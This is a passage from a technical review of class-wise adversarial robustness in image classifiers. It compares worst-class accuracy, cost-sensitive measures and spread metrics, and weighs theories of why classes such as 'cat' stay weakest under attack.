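CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in every class, so class imbalance can't explain why robust accuracy is so much lower for cats than for cars, and balancing the data can't fix it. Averaging the classes with equal weight doesn't reveal the problem either, since the ordinary average on CIFAR-10 already weights them equally. SVHN is weaker evidence on this point because low digits are more common in house numbers. In Xu and colleagues' SVHN results, the digit 1 had the lowest robust error and 8 the highest, which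 the rarity of 8s could partly explain.

Xu and colleagues also tested a model with standard training. On clean CIFAR-10 images, its error was 11.3% for cats and 1.8% for cars. Under PGD at 8/255, its error was 100% in every class, so the gap between classes disappeared only because the attack always succeeded.

Adversarial training helped every class, but by different amounts. It lowered robust error by 65.7 points for cars and 17.3 points for cats, and raised clean error by 4.3 points for cars and 23.5 points for cats. Of all the classes, cats lost the most clean accuracy and gained the least robust accuracy. Even so, their robust accuracy rose from zero to about 17%, so the case for reporting the worst class is not a case against adversarial training.

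All classes reach 100% error here because the attack budget is large. Pethick and colleagues also observed class gaps under attack after standard training, and these gaps can appear when the budget is small enough that the model still classifies some images correctly. Xu and colleagues attribute the unequal effect of adversarial training to some classes being inherently harder than others. A later section examines this explanation.

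### Whether the attacker chooses the class

An attacker often needs images of a particular class to be misclassified. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter, for instance, gains nothing from the filter's errors on pictures of cats. The relevant figure is robust accuracy on the banned class, or the minimum over the banned classes if any of them would serve the attacker. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, similarly argue that only some misclassifications are valuable to an adversary. Getting a malicious program labelled benign, for example, is usually worth much more to an attacker than the reverse.

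The worst-class argument fits better when the attacker wants to cause errors of any kind. A vandal who alters road signs can choose which type of sign to alter, though only from those on the road. The attacker may not need access to the model to find the weak class. Cats were the weakest CIFAR-10 class under every combination of defence and attack that Tian and colleagues tested, so an attacker could guess the weak class from published results.

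An attacker who can choose the class can often choose the image too. With a copy of the model, they can try many images and use only one on which the attack works. If each attempt uses a new image and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries five car images against Xu and colleagues' model has an 88% chance of at least one success, even though cars are the best-protected class. With cats, the chance is above 99.9%. The two classes differ by 48 points in accuracy but only 12 points in the attacker's chance of success.

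Worst-class accuracy measures robustness to an attacker who can choose the class but not the image. That level of control is realistic when the target is a road sign already standing at a junction. The measure is too pessimistic if the attacker cannot choose the class. If they can retry until an attack succeeds, it is too optimistic.

### Whether the weakest class is the costliest

Examples in this literature often use a class that is both weak and important, such as pedestrians or stop signs. Both qualities matter, but the weakest class may not be the most important one. Shah and colleagues' example of a system with almost no robustness on pedestrians is hypothetical. Benz, Xu, Tian and their colleagues measured robustness on digits, house numbers and general photographs, not driving scenes. In CIFAR-10, cats are the weakest class, while cars and trucks, which matter more on a road, are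 among the strongest.

The weakest class can also change with the type of threat. Benz and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 model on adversarial examples and on images with natural corruptions such as frost and pixelation. Cats were the weakest class under attack, but dogs were weakest under most of the corruptions. An evaluator concerned with both can't assume that one test identifies the weakest class for each.

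Worst-class accuracy also treats every wrong label alike. Tian and colleagues recorded a TRADES model's predictions for the 1,000 cat images in the CIFAR-10 test set under the Temperature-PGD attack. The model labelled 262 correctly, 254 as dogs, 387 as other animals and 97 as vehicles. Its robust accuracy on cats was 26.2%, but it classified 90.3% of them as animals. If an application only needs to tell animals from vehicles, the 26.2% figure greatly exaggerates the problem.

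The higher figure is still not a safe estimate, because the attack only had to move the prediction away from "cat", and the nearest wrong answer was usually another animal. An attacker who aimed for a vehicle label might succeed more often. To measure the harmful error properly, an evaluator has to run an attack that targets it.

The same issue affects the pedestrian example. CIFAR-100 has separate classes for babies, boys, girls, men and women. Benz and colleagues found that their model confused these classes with each other far more than with reptiles. A low score for "woman" might mean that the model classifies women as girls, an error that doesn't affect whether a car should brake.

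### When costs or a named class serve better

Zhang and Evans propose measuring the harm directly with a cost matrix. The entry C_jk is the cost of an attacker turning an image of class j into one that the model labels k. An entry of zero means that the error doesn't matter. The robust cost is the average over the images that have at least one costly wrong label:

$$\text{robust cost} = \frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{i=1}^{N_s} \sum_{k \ne y_i} C_{y_i k}\, v_{ik}$$

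N_s is the number of such images, and v_ik is 0 if a proof rules out label k for image i within the budget and 1 otherwise. If the proof fails for several wrong labels, their costs add up. Suppose the matrix has a 1 for every wrong label in one class's row and 0 everywhere else. An image of that class then counts as an error if the proof fails for at least one wrong label, and the share of such errors is 1 minus the class's certified accuracy. Named-class accuracy is therefore the case in which the evaluator knows that only one class matters. Reporting the worst class means repeating this calculation for each class and keeping the worst result.

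When the relative harm of each type of error is known, choosing a model by its worst-class accuracy can be a mistake. Suppose two models sort tissue images into malignant and benign, with equally many of each. Under attack, model P correctly classifies 70% of the malignant images and 45% of the benign ones, while model Q correctly classifies 55% and 60%. Q has the higher worst-class accuracy, at 55% against 45%. But if a missed malignant tumour counts as 10 units of harm and a false alarm as 1, the expected harm per attacked image is 1.78 for P and 2.45 for Q, so P is the better choice.

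Ignoring harmless errors can also strengthen a proof of safety. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) computes the largest change to an image that provably can't cause a harmful error. For a correctly classified image, this change is at least as large as the largest one that provably can't cause any error, because the proof has fewer wrong labels to rule out. A model may therefore offer useful protection against harmful errors even if its ordinary robustness is poor.

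It is hard to know how much each kind of error matters. Zhang and Evans acknowledge that MNIST and CIFAR-10 have no obvious cost matrices that correspond to real security applications, so they had to invent some for their experiments. Anyone who publishes a general-purpose model has the same problem, since its users will have different priorities. Worst-class accuracy is a sensible figure to publish then, because the publisher doesn't have to guess which class will matter.

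Reporting worst-class accuracy also guards against inflating a named class's score by predicting that class too often. Benz and colleagues gave the cat class extra weight during standard training and measured clean accuracy. At 100 times the normal weight, accuracy on cats rose from 83.7% to 97.0%, but overall accuracy fell from 92.9% to 60.9%. A model that labelled everything "cat" would score 100% on cats and zero on every other class, so its worst-class accuracy would be zero. An evaluator who reports accuracy for a named class should therefore also report how often the model gives that label to other images.

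Few supporters of reporting worst-class accuracy want it to replace average accuracy. Li and Liu score a training method by its relative gain in worst-class accuracy minus its relative loss in average accuracy, both measured against the same model trained without the method. The score is zero or negative if average accuracy falls by at least as large a proportion as worst-class accuracy rises.

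## The case for reporting the whole spread across classes

Worst-class accuracy gives no information about the other classes except that none scores lower. Model A from the first section averages 46%, with its worst class at 17% and two others below 40%. Another model could have the same average and worst-class accuracy with its other nine classes all at 49% or 50%. Supporters of a third view therefore want a number that summarises how much all the classes differ. Benz and colleagues argued early on that reducing the discrepancy between classes deserves attention alongside robustness. Shah and colleagues consider a measure that uses every class more informative than one that uses only the extremes.

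A single class's accuracy can also change a lot from one checkpoint to the next. In *CFA*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) tracked a CIFAR-10 model through adversarial training. Between many neighbouring epochs, its worst-class robust accuracy changed by nearly 10 points while the average changed by less than 1. The average peaked at 53.2% in epoch 108, when worst-class accuracy was 23.5%. Two epochs later, the average was 52.6% and worst-class accuracy was 28.1%. A statistic that covers all the classes, such as the standard deviation, is less sensitive to a change in one of them. If cat accuracy in the PGD-trained model of Tian and colleagues rose from 25.3% to 35.3% and nothing else changed, worst-class accuracy would rise by 40% in relative terms, but the standard deviation across classes would fall by only 11%.

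### Five measures on the same two models

The simplest measures of spread are the gap between the best and worst classes and the variance. With Ā for the mean of the K class-wise accuracies, they are

$$\text{gap} = \max_k A_k - \min_k A_k, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(A_k-\bar A\right)^2$$

In 2021, Tian and colleagues reported both the gap in robust accuracy between the best and worst classes and the variance across classes. The gap depends only on those two classes, while the variance uses all of them but is hard to interpret because its unit is squared percentage points.

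The normalized standard deviation (NSD) divides the standard deviation by the mean:

$$\text{NSD} = \frac{\sqrt{\text{variance}}}{\bar A}$$

Croce and colleagues used this ratio in their analysis of RobustBench models. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, treat it as a joint measure of robustness and fairness because a higher average also lowers the ratio.

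Worst-10% robust accuracy is the mean over the weakest tenth of the classes. If A₍₁₎ is the lowest class-wise accuracy, A₍₂₎ the next lowest and so on, then

$$A_{10\%} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} A_{(j)}, \qquad m = \frac{K}{10}$$

The Gini coefficient comes from economics, where it measures inequality of income. Lin (2026), in *Discovering the Hidden Role of Gini Index In Prompt-based Classification*, puts class accuracies in the place of incomes:

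$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}|A_i-A_j|}{2K^2\bar A}$$

The Gini coefficient of per-class robust accuracy is the average absolute difference in accuracy between two randomly drawn classes, divided by twice the mean accuracy. With K classes, it is 0 when all have equal accuracy and (K − 1)/K when only one has nonzero accuracy.

The table shows the five measures for models A and B from the first section and for two more invented models. "Half of A" has half of model A's accuracy in every class, and "Flat" has 10% accuracy in every class.

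| Measure | A | B | Half of A | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (%) | 46 | 46 | 23 | 10 |
| Gap (points) | 49 | 4 | 24.5 | 0 |
| Variance (squared points) | 189.8 | 2.0 | 47.5 | 0 |
| NSD | 0.300 | 0.031 | 0.300 | 0 |
| Worst-10% (%) | 17 | 44 | 8.5 | 10 |
| Gini | 0.166 | 0.017 | 0.166 | 0 |

All five measures favour model B over model A, but by different amounts. Model A's gap is 12 times model B's, and its variance is 95 times model B's. With ten classes, the worst 10% is a single class, so the worst-10% row is the same as worst-class accuracy.

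The measures can give conflicting results when models differ in average accuracy. Halving a model's accuracy in every class improves its gap and variance. NSD and the Gini coefficient stay the same because they measure spread relative to the mean, and only worst-10% accuracy gets worse. The flat model scores perfectly on all four measures of spread, although its 10% accuracy is what random guessing would achieve on ten classes without any attack. A low gap can therefore mean that a model protects all its classes equally badly. When an attack succeeds on every image, NSD and the Gini coefficient are undefined, so Zhao and colleagues print a dash for NSD.

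Chance also affects the gap. With 1,000 test images per class, ten classes with the same true accuracy of 46% would show an average gap of almost 5 points. Model B's gap of 4 points would then be no evidence that its classes differ in true accuracy. For a hundred classes with 100 images each and the same true accuracy of 50%, the expected gap is about 25 points.

### The same disagreements in real models

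These conflicts also occur in real results. One can calculate NSD and the Gini coefficient from the class-wise accuracies that Tian and colleagues reported for their CIFAR-10 models under PGD-20.

| Training | Average (%) | Worst class (%) | Gap | Variance | NSD | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 52.1 | 25.3 | 46.3 | 224.3 | 0.287 | 0.159 |
| TRADES | 56.3 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 263.6 | 0.288 | 0.161 |
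| MART | 58.2 | 35.4 | 42.6 | 235.1 | 0.263 | 0.146 |

The MART model beats the PGD-trained one in all ten classes but has higher variance, so choosing the model with lower variance would mean choosing the one that is worse in every class. TRADES beats PGD training in eight classes and has a wider gap, while the two relative measures are practically tied.

Dividing by the mean doesn't always prevent such choices. In Zhao and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results under PGD, WAT has a lower NSD than RSLAD, a method that trains a small model to imitate a larger robust one (0.567 against 0.598). But WAT's class accuracies are closer together mainly because its strong classes are less accurate than RSLAD's. WAT also has a lower average accuracy (21.2% against 31.2%) and a lower worst-10% accuracy (5.3% against 7.4%).

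A measure of spread therefore needs the average beside it. The two together can put a floor under the worst class. For a given mean and standard deviation, one class falls furthest behind when all the others are equal, which gives

$$\min_k A_k \ \ge\ \bar A\left(1-\text{NSD}\cdot\sqrt{K-1}\right)$$

The floor on worst-class accuracy is 4.7% for model A and 41.8% for model B. The floor is above zero only if NSD is less than 1/√(K − 1), which is 0.333 for ten classes and 0.101 for a hundred. Zhao and colleagues tested adversarially trained ResNet-18 models under PGD. The models' NSDs on CIFAR-10 were between 0.216 and 0.332, so none of them could have a class at zero. On CIFAR-100 the NSDs were between 0.500 and 0.682, too high to guarantee that every class is above zero.

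The Gini coefficient is even less sensitive to a single failed class. If one of K classes has zero accuracy and all the others are equal, the coefficient is 1/K, or 0.01 for a hundred classes. Lin reports a similar case, in which a CLIP model classified unmodified CIFAR-100 images with a mean accuracy of 67%, but its accuracy ranged from 0% on the weakest class to 99% on the best. The Gini coefficient was 0.18, far below the 0.4 that Lin takes as a sign of strong imbalance. That threshold comes from research on how China distributes health resources. Lin says that a low value here means only that no class dominates.

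Lin also shows with four-class examples that relative and absolute measures of spread can rank two models in opposite orders. A model with class accuracies of 100%, 0%, 0% and 0% has a Gini coefficient of 0.75, and one with 100%, 100%, 0% and 0% has 0.50. But the mean absolute difference between two distinct classes is 50 percentage points for the first model and 67 for the second.

No single summary number shows how accuracy is spread across classes. In Tian and colleagues' PGD-trained model, four classes lie between 25% and 39% and six between 57% and 72%, so no class is within 5 points of the average. Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, found a similar pattern under AutoAttack, with one cluster of classes near 23% and another near 60%. With only ten classes, a paper can print all the accuracies in one line, and readers can compute whichever measure they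 prefer.

### The fairness elasticity coefficient

Zhi and colleagues propose a coefficient for comparing training methods. It measures how much a method improves the worst class relative to what it costs on average. With "base" for a model trained by a reference method, it is

$$\text{FEC} = \frac{e^{\Delta_{wc}}}{e^{\Delta_{avg}}}, \qquad \Delta_{wc} = \frac{A_{wc}-A_{wc}^{base}}{A_{wc}^{base}}, \qquad \Delta_{avg} = \frac{A_{avg}^{base}-A_{avg}}{A_{avg}^{base}}$$

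A value above 1 means the relative gain in the worst class exceeds the relative loss in the average. Zhi and colleagues borrow the name from economics, where an elasticity relates one percentage change to another. An ordinary elasticity can be negative, which makes it awkward to interpret, so they use exponentials to keep the result positive.

Dividing exponentials subtracts their exponents, so FEC is e raised to the power of Li and Liu's score from the previous section, and the two always rank methods in the same order. FEC is not strictly a measure of spread, because classes other than the worst affect it only through the average.

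FEC depends heavily on the baseline. Model B has an FEC of 4.9 against model A, while model A has 0.54 against model B. If the baseline's worst-class accuracy is near zero, a tiny improvement gives a large FEC, and if it is zero, FEC is undefined. On CIFAR-100 under PGD-100, Zhi and colleagues' baseline got 2% in its worst class, or two images out of 100. CFOL, the method of Pethick and colleagues, got four images right with almost the same average accuracy, and its FEC was 2.70.

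### Why larger datasets use the worst 10%

Zhao and colleagues report worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, they report accuracy on the worst 10% of classes. Their reasons are that worst-class accuracy on these two datasets is very low and that each class has few test images (100 on CIFAR-100 and 50 on Tiny-ImageNet). They credit the approach to Wei and colleagues, who gave the same reasons but averaged over the worst 20% of classes on Tiny-ImageNet. Figures from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

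The worst 10% of classes means ten classes on CIFAR-100 and twenty on Tiny-ImageNet. Both groups contain 1,000 test images, the same number as a single CIFAR-10 class. One more correct image raises worst-10% accuracy by 0.1 points, but it would raise the accuracy of a single class by 1 point on CIFAR-100 and 2 points on Tiny-ImageNet.

This finer scale helps separate methods. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, five of the seven training methods in Zhi and colleagues' comparison scored 1% on the worst class, and the other two scored 2%. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with the same architecture and attack, worst-10% accuracy ranged from 2.3% to 5.6% across 11 methods.

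On Tiny-ImageNet, worst-class accuracy can stop being useful. Under AutoAttack, RSLAD averaged 18.8% accuracy overall and 0.9% on the worst 10% of classes. That is nine correct images across twenty classes, so at least eleven classes had none. Fair-ARD, a competing method, reached 1.2% on its worst 10%, or twelve correct images, so at least eight classes had none. Worst-class accuracy would therefore be 0% for both models.

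Worst-10% accuracy can still hide a class at zero. A value of 5.6% on CIFAR-100 could come from ten similar classes, or from nine at about 6.2% and one at zero. Averaging also reduces, but doesn't remove, the downward bias from picking the lowest scores. In the earlier example of a hundred equally robust classes, it would raise the measured value from about 37.5% to about 41%, still well below the true 50%.

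### The GF-Score audit

The most systematic attempt to measure spread is the GF-Score audit, which Shah and colleagues published in April 2026. They examined 22 models from RobustBench, 17 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for ImageNet, without attacking any of them. The audit builds on the GREAT Score, which Li, Chen and Ho introduced in 2024. For an image x with true label y, this score is

$$g(x) = \sqrt{\pi/2}\cdot\max\left\{p_y(x)-\max_{j\ne y}p_j(x),\ 0\right\}$$

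where p_j(x) is the model's output for class j, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the correct class gets 0.7 and its closest rival 0.2, the margin is 0.5 and the score about 0.63. An image that the model misclassifies scores 0, and the maximum is about 1.25.

The score is a certified margin. If the method's assumptions hold, no change smaller than g(x) can alter the prediction. The size of a change is its ℓ2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values), not the largest single change. A class score of 0.28 is therefore a distance and does not mean 28% accuracy under PGD.

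Shah and colleagues average g(x) within each class, then recover the overall score by averaging the class scores, weighted by class size. They report zero numerical error for all 22 models. This confirms that the code sorts the images correctly, but the math guarantees the match, since any overall mean equals the size-weighted mean of its class means.

They then compute four indices from the class scores:

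- The Robustness Disparity Index (RDI) is the highest class score minus the lowest.
- The Normalized Robustness Gini Coefficient (NRGC) is the Gini coefficient of the class scores.
- Worst-Case Class Robustness (WCR) is the lowest class score.
- The Fairness-Penalized GREAT Score (FP-GREAT) is the mean class score minus λ times the RDI, with λ set to 0.5.

FP-GREAT penalizes differences between classes, following the United Nations' practice of lowering a country's development index for inequality. The penalty can lower the score even when no class gets worse. If only the strongest of ten classes improves, by 0.1, the mean rises by 0.01 and the RDI by 0.1, so FP-GREAT falls by 0.04. On CIFAR-10, the penalty moves the model Augustin2020 from second place to fifth and Wu2020 from sixteenth to fourteenth. On ImageNet, it makes the score negative for all five models.

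"Cat" had the lowest score in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models and "dog" in the other four, although in one of those four the two classes tied to three decimal places. "Automobile" was the strongest class in ten of the models. The pattern matches the attack-based results of the previous section, even though the audit uses a different norm and no attack.

Two ImageNet models, Salman_R18 and Wong2020, have a WCR of 0.000, and the same class is weakest in both. Their robust accuracies on RobustBench are 25.3% and 26.2%. Because g(x) is positive whenever the model classifies an image correctly, a class average this close to zero means that, even before any attack, the model got nearly all the images of that class wrong or right by a very small margin.

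Shah and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The method depends on generated images that resemble the real data. The certified margin can be far too conservative if a model's outputs poorly reflect its confidence. Before calibration, the scores on CIFAR-10 agree only moderately with RobustBench's ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.66 (1 means the same order and −1 the reverse). Rescaling the outputs raises the correlation to 0.87, but the method picks the scale by matching the models' clean accuracies, which assumes that more robust models also have higher clean accuracy. The published indices use the unscaled outputs. Five models are also a small sample for drawing conclusions about ImageNet, and the paper gives a confidence bound for the RDI but not for the NRGC or WCR.

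### Whether more robust models are less even

The audit claims that models with higher overall scores have larger differences between classes. Shah and colleagues conclude that current ways of improving robustness may make fairness worse. But their evidence is the RDI, a range, which grows when all the scores grow in proportion. The Gini coefficients in the same table provide a check.

| CIFAR-10 model | Overall score | RDI | NRGC | Weakest class |
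|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu2020 | 0.105 | 0.111 | 0.194 | 0.047 |
| Engstrom2019 | 0.126 | 0.234 | 0.327 | 0.024 |
| Rebuffi_R18 | 0.302 | 0.326 | 0.193 | 0.121 |
| Augustin2020 | 0.488 | 0.435 | 0.142 | 0.218 |
| Augustin_WRN_ext | 0.526 | 0.319 | 0.105 | 0.335 |

Across all 17 CIFAR-10 models, the overall score has a rank correlation of 0.90 with RDI and −0.81 with NRGC. The more robust models tend to have wider ranges across classes but to be more even relative to their scores. The signs stay the same if RobustBench's AutoAttack accuracy replaces the overall score, with correlations of 0.60 for RDI and −0.67 for NRGC.

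The range can be misleading. Every class scores higher in Augustin2020 than in Wu2020, since the weakest class in Augustin2020 scores 0.218 and the strongest in Wu2020 scores 0.158. Yet Shah and colleagues call Wu2020 the fairest of the CIFAR-10 models and Augustin2020 the most unequal, because they have the smallest and largest RDI.

The same problem is worse in the ImageNet results. The weakest class scores between 0.000 and 0.009 in all five models, so the RDI nearly equals the strongest class's score. The RDI rises from 1.126 in the model with the lowest overall score to 1.231 in the model with the highest, while the NRGC falls from 0.454 to 0.299.

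The Gini coefficient isn't neutral either because, like NSD, it falls whenever every class gains the same amount. Whether robust models are less even therefore depends on whether absolute or relative differences matter. The weakest class's score doesn't depend on that choice, and on CIFAR-10 it has a rank correlation of 0.93 with the overall score.

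## Whether uneven robustness comes from the classes or from adversarial training

Researchers explain the robustness gap between classes in two ways. One is that some classes are intrinsically harder, because their images vary more or resemble those of other classes. The other is that adversarial training creates the gap, or at least widens it, by raising the average at the expense of the weak classes.

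If uneven robustness comes from the classes, the same ones should be weak whatever the model, attack or defence. An undefended model should also show a gap between classes, provided the attack is mild enough to leave some images correctly classified. A class should become stronger or weaker when the other classes in the dataset change. If the unevenness comes from adversarial training, the gap should grow with the training budget, and an undefended model should be more even than a defended one at the same test budget. Both explanations can be true at once. Most theoretical analyses assume that one class is harder and derive how adversarial training affects it.

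### A model with two classes of unequal spread

Xu and colleagues study a case simple enough to solve exactly. Each image is a list of d values, and the two classes are equally common. In the easier class, the values are normally distributed around −η with standard deviation σ. In the harder class, they are normally distributed around η with standard deviation Kσ, where K is greater than 1, and this wider spread is the only reason the class is harder.

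A linear classifier adds up the values, adds a constant b, and predicts the harder class if the result is positive. All the values are equally informative, so the best classifier weights them equally and training only has to choose b. With Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, the errors on clean images are

$$E_{easy} = \Phi\left(\frac{b-d\eta}{\sqrt{d}\,\sigma}\right), \qquad E_{hard} = \Phi\left(-\frac{b+d\eta}{K\sqrt{d}\,\sigma}\right)$$

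Ordinary training picks the b that minimises the average of the two. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$b_{nat} = g(\eta) = \frac{K^2+1}{K^2-1}\,d\eta - K\sqrt{\frac{4d^2\eta^2}{(K^2-1)^2} + \frac{2\ln K}{K^2-1}\,d\sigma^2}$$

At this value, the boundary is more standard deviations from the easier class's centre than from the harder class's, so the harder class has the larger error even before any attack.

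An attacker with budget ε does the most damage by moving every value ε towards the boundary, which has the same effect as moving both class centres ε closer to zero. The best classifier under attack therefore uses the same formula with η − ε in place of η, giving b_rob = g(η − ε) for ε smaller than η. Since g increases with η, b_rob is lower than b_nat, and the robust classifier assigns more images to the easier class. On clean images, it makes fewer errors than the ordinary classifier on the easier class and more on the harder one.

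Suppose, using invented numbers, that each image is a single value (d = 1), with η = 2, σ = 1, K = 2 and ε = 1. Then b_nat is 0.34 and b_rob is −0.24, so the boundary moves from −0.34 to 0.24, towards the harder class.

| Classifier and test images | Easier class (%) | Harder class (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clean | 95.2 | 87.9 | 91.5 |
| Robust, clean | 98.7 | 81.1 | 89.9 |
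| Ordinary, attacked | 74.5 | 74.9 | 74.7 |
| Robust, attacked | 89.2 | 64.8 | 77.0 |

Xu and colleagues built the model partly to check whether the wider gap is just a by-product of lower average accuracy. In this example it isn't, because average clean accuracy falls by less than 2 points while the gap grows from 7 to 18 points and accuracy on the easier class improves.

In the attacked rows, the ordinary classifier is almost equally accurate on both classes, because a shift of 1 is a full standard deviation for the easier class but only half of one for the harder class. The robust classifier scores 15 points higher than the ordinary one on the easier class and 10 points lower on the harder class, which raises the average by 2 points and opens a gap of 24 points between the classes.

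On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy in every class and raised robust accuracy on cats from zero to about 17%. The model above can't reproduce these results because training can only move the boundary, which raises accuracy in one class and lowers it in the other. Xu and colleagues therefore add many weak features, each with a mean smaller than ε. An attacker can reverse these features, so the robust classifier ignores them. Both classes then lose clean accuracy, and the harder class loses more.

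### Training with a larger budget

If adversarial training widens the gap, more of it should widen the gap further. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness* (Ma, Wang and Liu, 2022) tested this by varying the training budget. Their theory uses a similar two-class model but lets the classes differ in frequency and in distance from zero as well as in spread. The classifier minimises robust error at a budget ε_train, and the evaluator attacks it at a budget ε_test ≥ ε_train. Their main theorem is that the variance of class-wise robust accuracy increases with ε_train if the harder class's spread is at least as large as the easier one's. They argue that a larger ε_train lowers the robust error of the easier class and raises that of the harder class.

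The theorem needs one more condition, that the harder class already has the lower robust accuracy. In the one-value example with a test budget of 1.5, the ordinary classifier gets 56% on the easier class and 66% on the harder one. As the training budget rises, the two accuracies converge, meet at a budget of about 0.3, and then move apart, reaching 88% and 46% at a training budget of 1.5. The condition is plausible on CIFAR-10, since cats are already the weakest class at ordinary training budgets.

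The experiments of Ma and colleagues cover three network architectures, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and training budgets from 4/255 to 16/255. In nearly all of them, both the average and the variance rise with the training budget. For ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, they also list four individual classes, tested with a single gradient step at 16/255:

| Training budget | Cat (%) | Deer (%) | Horse (%) | Ship (%) | Average of all ten (%) | Variance (squared points) |
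|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 12.0 | 17.5 | 39.9 | 34.2 | 28.9 | 124 |
| 8/255 | 10.9 | 16.7 | 49.6 | 53.5 | 37.7 | 236 |
| 12/255 | 8.9 | 13.7 | 50.4 | 60.4 | 39.4 | 315 |
| 16/255 | 7.8 | 13.7 | 51.4 | 62.4 | 41.3 | 389 |

The cat and deer columns are the best evidence here that training itself can harm a weak class. On the same test, the model trained at 16/255 scores 28 points higher on ships than the one trained at 4/255, but 4 points lower on cats. Sampling error in the test set is only about 1.3 points for a difference of this kind. Variation between training runs is a bigger worry, because Ma and colleagues give no error bars for it, and Wei and colleagues found that worst-class accuracy can change by nearly 10 points between neighbouring epochs. Still, cat accuracy falls at each step up from 4/255 to 16/255.

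The variance results are weaker evidence. All the tests use budgets of 16/255 or 20/255, at least twice the usual 8/255. Under PGD-20 at those budgets, the models trained with PGD at 4/255 average only about 1% to 5% accuracy, so their class accuracies have little room to vary. Under PGD-20 at 16/255, ResNet18's average rises from 3.5% to 22.5% as the training budget grows, and the variance across its classes rises from 10 to 128 squared points. But the standard deviation divided by the mean falls from about 0.9 to 0.5, so the classes become more even relative to their average. In the ResNet50 table above, the same ratio instead rises from 0.39 to 0.48. The results for the third architecture, a WideResNet, are harder to use because several figures are identical for two attacks, probably through a copying error.

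### What class imbalance adds

To explain their result, Ma and colleagues use the special case in which both classes have the same spread. A gap can then arise only if one class is more common. If the classes are equally common, the best boundary lies midway between their centres, and both have the same error at any training budget.

In *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) separate the effect of class imbalance from the effect of robustness itself. They also use a linear classifier and two normally distributed classes, but here the classes have equal spread and the majority class is R times as common as the minority. They measure accuracy on clean images only.

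One of their examples has m strong features with mean ±η and n weak ones with mean ±γ, all with a standard deviation of 1. The budget ε is larger than γ and smaller than η, so an attacker can reverse the weak features but not the strong ones. The clean errors are

$$E^{nat}_{\pm} = \Phi\left(\pm\frac{\ln R}{2S} - S\right), \qquad E^{rob}_{\pm} = \Phi\left(\pm\frac{\ln R}{2T} - \sqrt{m}\,\eta\right)$$

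where S = √(mη² + nγ²) and T = √m(η − ε). The plus sign is for the minority class and the minus sign for the majority.

Robustness changes both terms. The robust classifier does not use the weak features, so √m·η replaces the larger S and both classes lose accuracy. Hu and colleagues regard this loss as intrinsic to robustness. The denominator of the imbalance term also shrinks from S to T, which raises the minority class's error and lowers the majority's.

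Their numbers are m = 4, n = 48, η = 1, γ = 0.5, ε = 0.75 and R = e², so the majority class is about 7.4 times as common as the minority class. The ordinary classifier's error is below 0.1% on both classes, while the robust classifier's error is 50% on the minority class and below 0.1% on the majority. If the classes were equally common, the formula would give the robust classifier an error of 2.3% on each, so it would be less accurate than the ordinary classifier but have no gap between classes.

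The result depends on the shape of the distribution. Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the Cauchy distribution, in which extreme values are far more common. If the imbalance is large enough, the ordinary and the robust classifier both label everything as the majority class, so robustness does not widen the accuracy gap between the classes. Robustness narrows the gap if the class centres are far enough apart.

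In the experiments, adversarial training widened the gap in clean accuracy between classes whenever the classes were imbalanced. On MNIST, this effect grew with the imbalance. On CIFAR-10, where the task was to tell cats from dogs with a small network, the effect almost vanished at imbalance ratios of 5 and 10, because the ordinary classifier already got almost none of the minority class right.

This mechanism can't operate on standard CIFAR-10, which is balanced, but it may contribute in real applications. Hu and colleagues also found an error in another of Ma and colleagues' theorems, which states that adversarial training produces a larger variance in robust accuracy than ordinary training. The proof is missing a step, and the proof's final inequality fails at small budgets. The theorem on training budgets doesn't depend on that proof.

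### The same weak classes across attacks and defences

Tian and colleagues tested four defences against five attacks on CIFAR-10. In all 20 combinations, cats were the weakest class and cars the strongest. Three of the attacks used the model's own gradients, one used images made to fool another network, and one searched using only the model's outputs. On the images made to fool another network, the PGD-trained model's average accuracy was 80.2%, with 68.3% on cats and 87.7% on cars.

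Tian and colleagues conclude that the dataset plays an important part in which classes are weak. The 20 results, however, come from only four models, all adversarially trained. These results rule out an accident of one attack or one training run, but they can't show that the gap would exist without adversarial training. Xu and colleagues' model also predicts that the harder class will be the weak one every time.

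Class-wise errors before adversarial training are more informative. Xu and colleagues list each class's clean error after ordinary training and its robust error after adversarial training. The two lists have a rank correlation of 0.93 for PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and 0.85 for a wider network. Cats have the highest error in both lists and cars the lowest. The order of the classes is therefore largely visible in a model trained only on clean images.

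The pattern also appears with a defense other than training on attacked images. When Xu and colleagues tested randomized smoothing, the method behind the smoothed classifiers mentioned earlier, cats and dogs again had high errors, and cars and ships had low ones.

### Similarity to other classes

A class could be hard because its images vary a lot or because they resemble those of other classes. In *DAFA*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) argue that similarity matters more. When they attacked a TRADES model on CIFAR-10, it misclassified cats mostly as similar classes, especially dogs, and seldom as the easy non-animal classes. Tian and colleagues' results, described in an earlier section, show the same pattern.

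In their most persuasive experiment, Lee and colleagues trained one robust classifier on cats and four other animals, and another on cats and four kinds of vehicle. Cats had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes when grouped with other animals and the highest when grouped with vehicles. Since the cat images were the same in both cases, variability among those images can't explain the difference.

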